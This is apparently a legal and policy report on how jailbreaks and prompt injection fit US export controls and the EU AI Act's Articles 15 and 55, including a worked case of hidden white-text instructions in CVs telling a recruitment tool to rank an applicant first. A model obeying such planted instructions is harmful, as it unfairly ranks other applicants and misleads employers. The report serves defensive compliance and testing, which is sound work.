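Anthropic plans to use the CJS scale to decide how urgently to respond to new jailbreaks. Neither its draft nor Resilient Cyber's critique names a government or another company that has adopted the scale.

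### Any jailbreak, or only a serious one

A government could require companies to withdraw a model as soon as someone demonstrates a jailbreak. This rule would be easy to apply, because officials would not have to measure severity or trust the developer's assessment. But it would treat a jailbreak that reveals a well-known software flaw the same as one that helps someone attack a power grid, and it would leave few if any frontier models on sale. Many users would then turn to models that the government could not withdraw. The Chinese company behind GLM-5.2 launched it the day after Fable 5 went offline, and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers could not rely on American models.

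Anthropic criticised the June order as if it applied this rule, but the government never announced such a rule. Sacks said the administration had asked for a fix or a withdrawal, and Kessler spoke of evaluating risk. The end of the dispute also counts against Anthropic's reading, because the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had blocked one technique, even though Anthropic said at the time that it expected people to find more jailbreaks.

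Under a rule based on severity, someone has to judge quickly how dangerous a jailbreak is, often from disputed evidence. CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency do this through a permanent process. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, and choose a response proportionate to the risk, from a simple repair to cutting off public access. CNAS also suggested its own four axes for rating severity. One of them, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also through a long task carried out by an agent. Anthropic's draft does not score depth separately.

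This process would have been useful in June. Trying Amazon's technique on other models, and on code with harder flaws, would have tested the main claims on both sides before millions of people lost access.

### The November 2026 release pause

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause delayed some launches. Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and no particular incident had prompted that delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

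In June, Anthropic objected when the government withdrew a model because of a weakness in its safeguards. By November, it was holding back models because of its own doubts about their safeguards. The two positions are compatible. Anthropic argued in June that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, but a more capable model can do things that no other public model can, so the same gap in a classifier could do much more harm.

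The pause was voluntary, however. Anthropic set the standard, judged its own classifiers against it, and can decide when they are good enough. Amodei's essay proposed laws that would take some of that discretion away from companies by blocking the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match.

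## Article 15 of the AI Act and the resilience of high-risk systems

The US government acted against Fable 5 under export law, which sets no standard for how well a model must resist jailbreaks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, comes closer to setting one. Its strictness depends largely on a few qualifying words and on which duties they apply to.

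### Five paragraphs and their qualifiers

Article 15(1), available on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.

Consistent security is hard to achieve because a system becomes easier to attack once someone publishes a jailbreak for it, even if nobody changes the system. A provider that tests its system only before the first sale would not notice this increased vulnerability. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor consistent performance. They suggest that performance could count as consistent if it varies little over time, but how much variation is acceptable would depend on the context.

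Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not mention cybersecurity. Under paragraph 3, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

Paragraph 4 concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with the AI system. Providers can meet this duty partly through backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 concerns deliberate attacks and has three parts, each with different wording:

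| Provision | What it requires | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An "appropriate level" |
| Paragraph 4 | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | "As resilient as possible" |
| Paragraph 5, first part | Resilience to unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities | None |
| Paragraph 5, second part | Technical solutions for cybersecurity | "Appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" |
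| Paragraph 5, third part | Measures against attacks specific to AI | "Where appropriate" |

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, but the first part of paragraph 5 requires them to be "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues think the standard for attacks is slightly lower, because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own mistakes. But it could also be read as stricter, because "as possible" can excuse failures that the provider could not have prevented.

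Paragraph 4 also requires technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures against attacks. This matters for jailbreaks because some of the most useful protections are organisational, such as having staff who investigate suspicious accounts and a routine for fixing weaknesses quickly.

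### State of the art, residual risk and disclosure

Three other articles help determine what level is appropriate. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Recital 74, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* reproduces, applies the same test to cybersecurity. The phrase refers to accepted good practice, which is usually less advanced than the best research results. A provider therefore doesn't have to adopt every experimental defence, but it would struggle to justify omitting a protection that is standard among its competitors.

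A regulator could cite FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, in which two companies' flagship models resisted jailbreaking and two others failed, to argue that resisting known techniques had become achievable in ordinary commercial products. A provider could reply that success at two companies does not make a practice generally acknowledged, and that FAR.AI tested chat models, not high-risk systems.

Article 9 requires continuous risk management. According to Nolte and colleagues, it allows some risk to remain after the provider has taken its measures, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider first judges whether it is, and the authorities may later disagree.

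Article 13 sets out what the provider must tell the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect. They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could change that level. A statement that attacks succeeded 2% of the time would be of little use to an employer unless it specified whether the percentage was of attempts or requests, and whether the attacks were old or adaptive. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one metric than another, so providers could choose the most flattering one.

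### Jailbreaks by users and injections by outsiders

Suppose a recruiter uses a CV-ranking tool whose developer trained it never to guess whether an applicant is pregnant, and the recruiter finds a prompt that makes it guess. This is a jailbreak of a high-risk system, and it could lead directly to discrimination. The recruiter has changed the system's output by exploiting a vulnerability, which meets part of the test in paragraph 5, but has a valid login and works for the deployer, so is probably not an "unauthorised third party".

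One argument for including the recruiter is that permission to use a tool doesn't include permission to defeat its safeguards. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), also known as prEN 18282, gives this argument some support. It defines "direct prompt injection" as an attack in which someone gives a system instructions directly to make it behave contrary to its intended use. The definition has no exception for people with valid accounts. The draft was written to support paragraph 5, so its drafters apparently thought that such attacks could fall within that paragraph.

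The argument against counting the recruiter as a "third party" is that the term would then add almost nothing, since it would cover anyone who broke the rules. Recital 76 refers to "malicious third parties", which also suggests outsiders. EU legislators also used clearer language where they wanted to cover jailbreaks. Nolte and colleagues note that Recital 115, on the most capable general-purpose models, lists "circumvention of safety measures" as a threat.

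The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and applies even to a system with another purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Recital 12 of the Omnibus lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards, and requires providers to consider how people might circumvent them.

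The comparison only moderately supports excluding users from Article 15. Legislators wrote the ban two years later to address a different problem, so its wording is weak evidence of what they meant in 2024.

There is a stronger case for treating members of the public as "unauthorised third parties" than for treating the recruiter as one. Someone who applies for a benefit through a public agency's AI system is neither its provider nor its deployer. The agency has authorised that person to submit an application, but not to change how the system assesses it.

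If paragraph 5 does not cover a user's jailbreak, the provider may still have to deal with it under Article 9, because risk management must include reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider can easily foresee that a recruiter might jailbreak a system to learn about applicants' private lives. The provider would have to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, which in practice may be much the same as achieving an appropriate level of cybersecurity.

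It is also unclear which of the attacks listed in paragraph 5 would cover a jailbreak. The closest is "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. A nonsense suffix found by a program fits this description easily. A persuasive request in plain English fits less obviously, since the model does what the user asked, although the developer would call that a mistake. The draft standard defines an adversarial example narrowly, as a small change to a normal input, but its definition of model evasion covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. The Act's list is not exhaustive, so a jailbreak need not match any of its terms exactly.

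Prompt injection by an outsider raises few of these doubts. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV has no authority over the employer's software, wants to change its output, and exploits the model's failure to separate instructions from the material it reads. The draft standard calls this "indirect prompt injection" and mentions documents as one way to deliver it.

### What "resilient" requires

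The word "resilient" in Article 15 could describe an outcome, so that a system complies only if attacks on it fail. Paragraph 5 gives this reading some support, because its first part has no qualifier. *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a slide presentation by Laura Jugel, a legal and policy officer at the Commission's AI Office, also gives it some support, stating that a high-risk system that is not cybersecure is "by definition, not safe" under the Act. But the same slides call for state-of-the-art practice, which would be odd if only perfect protection counted. A staff presentation also does not bind the Commission or a court.

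A strict version of this reading would probably keep every high-risk system based on a large language model off the market. The legislators do not seem to have intended that. In the Omnibus, they included generative AI systems built on general-purpose models among the types of AI system that outside bodies can apply to assess for compliance. Assessing such systems would have little point if all of them were bound to fail.

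Another reading treats resilience as a matter of degree, with the required level depending on the risks and the state of the art. It relies on the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1, which applies to cybersecurity itself and not just to the technical solutions. Articles 8 and 9 support this reading, as does Recital 76, which refers to "a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks". Nolte and colleagues favour this approach. Its main weakness is that it sets no numerical threshold. A provider can always describe the level it has reached as appropriate, and only a regulator, a court or a good standard can override that claim.

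The duty might also be to take the right measures. Paragraph 5 lists five things the measures should do: prevent attacks, detect them, respond to them, resolve them and control for them. Four of the five are useful mainly once an attack is under way or has succeeded, which suggests that legislators expected some attacks to succeed. A provider could argue that it complies if all the appropriate measures are in place, whatever happens afterwards. However, paragraph 1 requires systems to "achieve" a level of cybersecurity. A provider that has installed filters, monitoring and a repair procedure has not achieved the required level if a schoolchild can still manipulate the system.

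The three readings lead to different results when an attack succeeds:

| Event | Outcome | Appropriate level | Set of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert succeeds after 100 hours, and the provider repairs the weakness the next day | Breach | Probably no breach | No breach |
| A technique that has been public for a year works at the first attempt | Breach | Probably a breach | No breach if the provider had taken the right measures |
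| Nobody has attacked the system, and the provider has never tested it | No breach so far | Probably a breach | Breach |

The middle reading has the best support in the text because it accounts for the qualifiers without making "resilient" meaningless. It also resembles the test legislators chose when they dealt with circumvention directly. Under Recital 12 of the Omnibus, safeguards against the banned images are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. No court has yet had to choose between the readings, because the duties do not apply until December 2027.

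### A CV with hidden instructions

A small software company might buy access to a frontier model and build a tool that ranks job applicants. If the company sells the tool to employers under its own name, it is the provider and the employers are deployers. An applicant could then add white text on a white background to a CV, telling the model to rank the applicant first, and a recruiter who opened the file would see nothing unusual.

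The provider begins with the risk assessment. The people most at risk are the other applicants, who may lose an interview to someone less qualified without learning why. The employer may also hire the wrong person. An applicant could also use hidden text to try to make the tool reveal information about other applicants, which would be a confidentiality attack.

The provider then has to estimate how often an attack might succeed. Suppose the tool reads 200,000 CVs a year and 1% of them, or 2,000, contain hidden instructions. Between 10 and 170 applicants a year would succeed at the per-attempt success rates in Dziemian and colleagues' competition (0.5% to 8.5%). The competition used different tasks, and its participants had advantages that most applicants lack. The provider would also have to plan for the possibility that someone publishes a text that works on this tool 60% of the time. If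 all 2,000 applicants copied it, 1,200 of them would succeed.

Next, the provider chooses its measures. Nolte and colleagues suggest deciding whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by asking whether it would disappear if ordinary software replaced the model. A simple program that counts keywords would not follow an instruction in a CV, so vulnerability to such instructions is specific to AI. But an applicant could manipulate the same program by hiding a hundred keywords in white text. The provider therefore also has an ordinary software problem, because its tool reads text that a human cannot see.

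The five aims in paragraph 5 might lead to the following measures:

| Aim | Possible measure in the recruitment tool |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Give the model only the text that a person would see on the page |
| Detect | Compare the visible text with everything in the file, and flag differences |
| Respond | Take a flagged CV out of the automatic ranking and send it to a recruiter |
| Resolve | Repair the weakness and score the affected applicants again |
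| Control | Score each CV separately, and give the model no access to other applicants' data |

Removing hidden text does not stop an applicant from writing an instruction in ordinary type and hoping no recruiter reads that far. Detection also produces false alarms. A CV may contain invisible descriptions of images for blind readers, and a tool that automatically rejected every file with invisible text could disadvantage disabled applicants. This is a reason to send flagged CVs to a person and to measure accuracy separately for different groups of applicants. Nolte and colleagues derive the need for separate measurement from the Act's rules on technical documentation.

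The provider must then test the whole tool. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider should assess each component individually and combine the results. Their list of components, which draws partly on a 2023 report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes user interfaces, databases and software that processes inputs and outputs. Good results for the underlying model are not enough, because the software that turns a PDF into text may matter just as much.

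Static tests would be weak evidence of resilience, since Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated defences such as Spotlighting, and a recruitment tool might well use a similar defence. The provider should therefore use testers who know how its defences work and can adapt their attacks. If 3,000 independent attempts of one kind all fail, then by the rule of three the success rate for that kind is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the system faced 2,000 such attempts a year, at most about two would succeed on average. This limit would not apply to new kinds of attack.

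Before selling the tool, the provider must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and prepare technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. An outside body will not normally check this decision first, because biometric systems are currently the only listed use that may need such a check under the AI Act. Providers of recruitment tools assess their own compliance, and the authorities can inspect them later.

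The instructions for use should give employers the tool's accuracy, the kinds of hidden instruction the provider tested, their success rates and how much effort the testers put in. They should also describe conditions that could worsen the results, such as scanned documents or languages the provider did not test. If the risk is acceptable only when a recruiter reads the CVs of the highest-ranked applicants, the instructions have to state this, because an employer that skips this step would be running a riskier system than the provider assessed.

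The recruitment provider's work continues after the sale, because a new version of the model may be easier to attack, as Franco's results for Claude Fable 5.1 suggest. The provider would need to repeat its tests before moving to a new version, even if the supplier described the update as minor. It also needs a plan in case the model becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 did in June 2026. It could switch to another model to keep the tool running, but it would have to test that model against hidden instructions too.

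### What the provider needs from the model's supplier

A small software company can't see how its supplier trained the model and may not know which attacks the supplier has tried. Article 25, as amended by the Omnibus, therefore requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the software company, as provider, needs to comply fully with the Act.

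For the recruitment tool, a useful agreement would cover:

- results of prompt-injection tests on the exact version of the model that the tool uses, and any weaknesses the supplier knows about
- which filters the supplier runs, and whether they check for hidden instructions or only for dangerous subjects such as weapons
- permission to attack the model for testing, since a supplier's ordinary terms may forbid it
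- advance notice of changes to the model or its filters, and the option to stay on an older version while testing the new one
- prompt warnings about newly discovered attacks.

Safeguards that make a frontier model hard to jailbreak for help with biological weapons may not stop it from following an instruction to rank a job applicant higher.

The law does not entitle the company to everything on this list. What counts as "necessary" information is negotiable, and a large supplier has much more bargaining power than a small customer. However, the Omnibus strengthened the customer's position by making breaches of these duties punishable by a fine.

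When a company turns a finished AI system, such as a chatbot, into a high-risk one, the original provider must give the new provider technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignored this exclusion would become responsible for the system without having a right to that information or access.

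Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need to make a written agreement, but this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, even open-weight ones. The Omnibus does not explain how a company that downloads such a model from a public website is supposed to negotiate an agreement with the model's developer. The company can at least test the model as thoroughly as it likes and keep the same version indefinitely.

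As the provider, the company that sells the recruitment tool has to show that the tool complies with Article 15, even if the model's supplier has met all of its own duties, such as those in Article 55 for the most capable models.

### Standards and guidelines

A small provider could reasonably want a more precise requirement than "appropriate". In EU product law, harmonised standards usually supply the detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission checks whether they reflect the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow the standard have a presumption of conformity. The presumption covers only the legal requirements the standard addresses.

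The AI standards are late. Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission originally asked for them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible, later decided to speed up the work. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets them skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation has a positive outcome. Comments from the consultation then go into the next version, so a weakness raised in them could remain in the first published standard.

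CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published standard supporting the Act, a quality management standard. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the standard took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It can help the recruitment company show that it has proper procedures for developing and checking its product, but it does not specify how resistant the product must be to attack.

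The most helpful standard would be prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC released the draft in May 2026. The public consultation ended on 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute DIN. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standard among those still under development.

The draft sets out much the same steps as the recruitment example. The provider identifies the circumstances in which people will use the system, then its vulnerabilities, the threats and the risks. The provider then selects measures for each kind of attack under the five aims of paragraph 5. Separate sections cover threats to generative AI, what testers should assume an attacker knows, red-teaming and the criteria for accepting a test result.

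The draft is fairly clear about what "resilient" means. One of its principles is that "it is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks", so it aims for measures that are proportionate, evidence-based and in line with the state of the art, not for a guarantee against every possible attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify the choice in its documentation. This fits the middle reading of Article 15, although the draft's long list of measures also gives some support to the view that compliance means taking the right measures.

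CEN-CENELEC warns that the draft may change without notice and that nobody should treat it as a European Standard. Even the final version would be voluntary, so a provider could comply in another way, but it would then have to justify its level of cybersecurity as appropriate without relying on the standard.

The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Article 15. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, though the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements for such systems. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the Act with other product laws, but none for those on Article 15. Until the Article 15 guidelines appear, providers have little official help in deciding whether a user's jailbreak falls under the article.

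### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Article 15 was due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed it because the standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

The new dates depend on why a system is high-risk:

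| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Machinery is now treated separately. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

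The dates are fixed, so they will apply even if prEN 18282 is not finished. The recruitment company would then have to work out what "appropriate" means from the Act, any guidelines and the published evidence about attacks.

The company might also have no duty under Article 15 for some time. The Act does not apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers without complying. Replacing the underlying model could well be a significant change, although the Omnibus does not say so. A company that wanted to avoid Article 15 would therefore have a reason to keep an old model, even when a newer one was better at ignoring hidden instructions.

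## Article 55 and the Code of Practice for models with systemic risk

The provider of a frontier model can have duties under the AI Act even if nobody uses the model in a high-risk system. Article 55 covers general-purpose models capable enough to pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Unlike the duties in Article 15, those in Article 55 already apply. Providers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and those whose models were on the market before then have until 2 August 2027.

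Many jailbreaks, such as one that gets a model to reveal the ending of a detective novel, have nothing to do with systemic risk. The definition, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, covers risks that come from the special abilities of the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on a model. A jailbreak that helps people make a biological weapon could qualify, and Recital 110 lists weapons development and offensive hacking among the risks to consider.

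### Four duties

The official text from the Council of the EU gives providers of these models four duties on top of the documentation duties that apply to other general-purpose models:

| Duty | Operative words | How a jailbreak could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" | The provider has to look for jailbreaks and record what it finds |
| Risk mitigation | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | The provider has to reduce the danger from jailbreaks that could cause large-scale harm |
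| Incident reporting | Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | The provider has to report if a jailbreak leads to serious harm |
| Cybersecurity | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Depends on whether cybersecurity includes jailbreaks |

None of these duties requires a model to withstand every jailbreak. Finding one in testing can help the provider comply, because the testing is meant to identify and mitigate risks. A provider can mitigate a risk without eliminating it, and "adequate" protection need not be perfect.

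The duties are still demanding. A provider that commissions good tests but ignores the results has met at most the first duty. The tests must also follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, so a provider that tried only a list of old public jailbreaks would struggle to defend its evaluation after Nasr and colleagues' results.

### Circumvention in Recital 115

Article 55 does not mention jailbreaks, but under Recital 115, cybersecurity protection against malicious use or attacks "should duly consider" several threats, including "circumvention of safety measures", which is what a jailbreak is.

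A critic of the AI companies could combine the recital with the article's fourth duty to argue that providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity, that cybersecurity includes protection against circumvention, and that a model an expert can jailbreak in an afternoon is not adequately protected. This is a reasonable argument against a provider with very weak safeguards. It does not support a duty to prevent all jailbreaks, because a provider can duly consider a threat without eliminating it, and the recital's standard is protection "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved".

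Most of its examples are measures against theft and leaks, such as securing the model's weights, servers and data, and controlling who can enter the building. These measures do little to stop a customer from jailbreaking the model with a clever prompt.

Recitals also carry less weight than articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, explains that recitals do not bind on their own, but that authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble cannot justify departing from an act's provisions. Recital 115 can therefore help a court decide that "cybersecurity" in Article 55 includes resistance to jailbreaks, but it cannot create a separate duty.

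Whether jailbreaks count as a cybersecurity issue may make little difference, because the provider must mitigate any systemic risk they create either way. Recital 110 supports this by listing "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk.

### What signatories of the Code promise

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these short duties into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary. Jailbreaks fall under its Safety and Security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted as independent experts appointed by the Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

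Each signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework that explains how it will manage systemic risk. The framework must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. For example, a company might set one tier for models that can give a novice substantial help with a known biological weapon, and a higher tier for models that can help an expert develop a new one. The framework must also describe the safeguards the company would need at each tier and justify its criteria for accepting the remaining risk.

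A signatory may release a model, or keep it on the market, only if it has determined that the risks are "acceptable". That determination must include a safety margin, partly because people may circumvent the model's safeguards. Suppose a company decides that it can accept the biological risk if an expert would need at least 20 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and its own testers need 50. If the company halves that figure to allow for better attackers, it gets 25 hours and can release the model. If its testers had needed only 30 hours, the adjusted figure would be 15, and the company would have to improve its safeguards before releasing the model. The Code does not prescribe these numbers or require companies to measure safeguards in hours.

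Under the Code's commitment on safeguards, Measure 5.1 requires appropriate safety mitigations, including that they be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". A fine-tuning attack retrains a model to remove its refusals. Because safeguards need only be "sufficiently" robust, one successful attack does not prove that a signatory has breached the commitment. The measure also lists possible safeguards, such as refusal training, input and output filters, and access limited to vetted users.

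The Code covers cybersecurity in a separate commitment, mainly about stolen weights and unauthorised access. It therefore treats jailbreaks as a safety problem, which weakens the argument that they fall under Article 55's cybersecurity duty, although a court does not have to follow the Code's arrangement.

The chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but signatories have to consider the software around a model because it can affect how well the safeguards work. A company can therefore count an output classifier in its favour if the classifier is present wherever the company offers the model. If business customers can buy access without the classifier, the company needs to assess that version too.

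Signatories to the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's process or the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The Act is less strict, since Recital 114 calls for internal or independent external testing "as appropriate".

The company puts the results in a Model Report and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. It must also describe the safeguards and their limitations. In practice, a signatory has to state in the report how hard it believes its model is to jailbreak.

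### Who decides whether safeguards are sufficient

The company sets the risk tiers, chooses the safeguards and first decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the AI Office can disagree. According to the Code, following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A harmonised standard would give a presumption of conformity, but none exists yet for Article 55.

The chapter specifies "a way of complying" with some of the Act's obligations, according to the chairs' statement on the Future of Life Institute's copy. Article 55 requires a provider that chooses another way to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that such a provider compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. They also warn that the provider may receive more requests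 for information than signatories do.

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, then the name of the company behind Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list, although Chinese companies produce many of the leading open-weight models. Whether or not they signed, all of these companies have the same duties under Article 55 if they supply a model with systemic risk in the EU.

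### A seven-hour jailbreak after release

Suppose the company in the example above has signed the Code and released its model. In its Model Report, the company states that the biological risk is acceptable because an expert would need at least 20 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Two months later, independent testers report that they needed only seven hours to find one.

The company should first reproduce the attack and find out what it makes possible. If the model's answers are vague or wrong, the danger may be small. If they are about as accurate as an unprotected model's, as in UK AISI's tests, the company has a serious problem. It also needs to know what access the testers had. An attacker who couldn't see the classifiers' scores and could be banned might need far longer than seven hours, but the company would need evidence for that claim.

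If the result holds up, the reasoning in the Model Report has failed by the company's own standard. The Code requires a signatory to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been "materially undermined". The company must then repeat its full risk assessment, from identifying the risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. It may also have to review its framework, because the Code's examples of when to do so include safeguards that have become "materially less effective".

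The company cannot continue as before while the risk is unacceptable. Depending on the danger, it might block the technique, restrict biological questions to vetted customers or withdraw the model. A filter that recognises only the testers' wording would be a poor fix, since slight rewording might get around it. The company should look for variations of the technique, have someone attack the new safeguard, and check its records for earlier uses.

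The company then has to record what it found, what it changed and why it now considers the risk acceptable. It must give the AI Office the updated Model Report within five business days of confirming it. The Code allows a "reasonable" time to complete the update, which could mean days for a simple repair and longer for a redesign.

The jailbreak is probably not a serious incident by itself. Recital 155 describes serious incidents as those leading to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights obligations. A successful test causes none of these. If the records show that someone used the technique and people died, the company has ten days under the Code to send a first report after learning of the model's involvement, or two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.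 act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission's reporting template, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Whether the company has broken the law depends mostly on what it did before and after the discovery:

| What the company did | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Tested thoroughly before release, reassessed promptly and made an effective repair | Probably no breach |
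| Never tested its biological safeguards | Breach from the day of release, even if nobody had found a jailbreak |
| Confirmed the jailbreak but changed nothing for two months | Probably a breach of the duty to mitigate |
| Made a repair but concealed the jailbreak when the AI Office asked for a list | Grounds for a fine for misleading information |
| Learned that the jailbreak had caused deaths and did not report it | Breach of the duty to report |

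Article 55 sets no deadline for repairing a safeguard, so nobody can name the exact day the breach began in the third case. The delay becomes harder to defend the longer the company waits and the more dangerous the information is.

The AI Office could also decide that the original release was unlawful because safeguards that lasted seven hours were inadequate. That would depend on the state of the art at the time. Seven hours was a good result when UK AISI reported it in late 2025, but by June 2026 Fable 5 had withstood over 1,000 hours of bounty attempts. Although the two tests are not directly comparable, a provider would have found it harder to justify releasing a model with seven-hour safeguards in 2026 than in 2025.

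### When the provider cannot repair the model

Most of the repairs above are impossible for an open-weight model, because people can keep using the old version after the provider publishes a safer one.

Recital 112 of the AI Act states that compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" after an open-source release, and gives this as a reason for providers to notify the AI Office early. The Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. Foreign providers of models with systemic risk also need a legal representative in the EU. A company in Beijing that offers the weights of such a model in the EU therefore has the same four duties as Anthropic or OpenAI.

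Before releasing a model, the provider should assume that some users will remove its refusals and decide whether it would still be acceptably safe. This is the provider's most important decision. Measure 5.1 requires the provider to take the model's "release and distribution strategy" into account, and the measure's reference to fine-tuning attacks is especially relevant to open-weight models. If the model would be acceptably safe without its refusals, testers finding a jailbreak in seven hours changes very little. Otherwise, the provider has probably breached Article 55 by releasing the model, however long the refusals withstand jailbreaking.

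The provider can still remove dangerous material from the training data, or offer the model only through its own service at first and publish the weights later if nothing worrying emerges. Waiting helps only if the provider tests the model seriously in the meantime and is willing to cancel the release of the weights.

The case is harder if the provider reasonably judged the unprotected model to be safe and researchers later discover a dangerous ability that its tests missed. The provider would still have to reassess the risk and tell the AI Office. It could take down its own download page, ask other websites to do the same and warn the people most at risk, but it could not undo the release. Since the law cannot reasonably require the impossible, a prompt and honest response should count in the provider's favour, although the AI Office may ask why the provider did not find the ability earlier.

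The EU's new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images without consent is more lenient about circumvention than Article 55. Under Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), providers should plan for foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". Retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals might well count as significant modification. Article 55 contains no such limit, and the possible harm from a biological weapon is a good reason not to infer one.

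### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can request documents and other information, including a provider's records of its adversarial tests. If these are insufficient, or if the AI Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, and can make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It must consider whether an outside expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. UK AISI relied on companies to give it privileged access voluntarily, but the AI Office can obtain similar access by decision,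 and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

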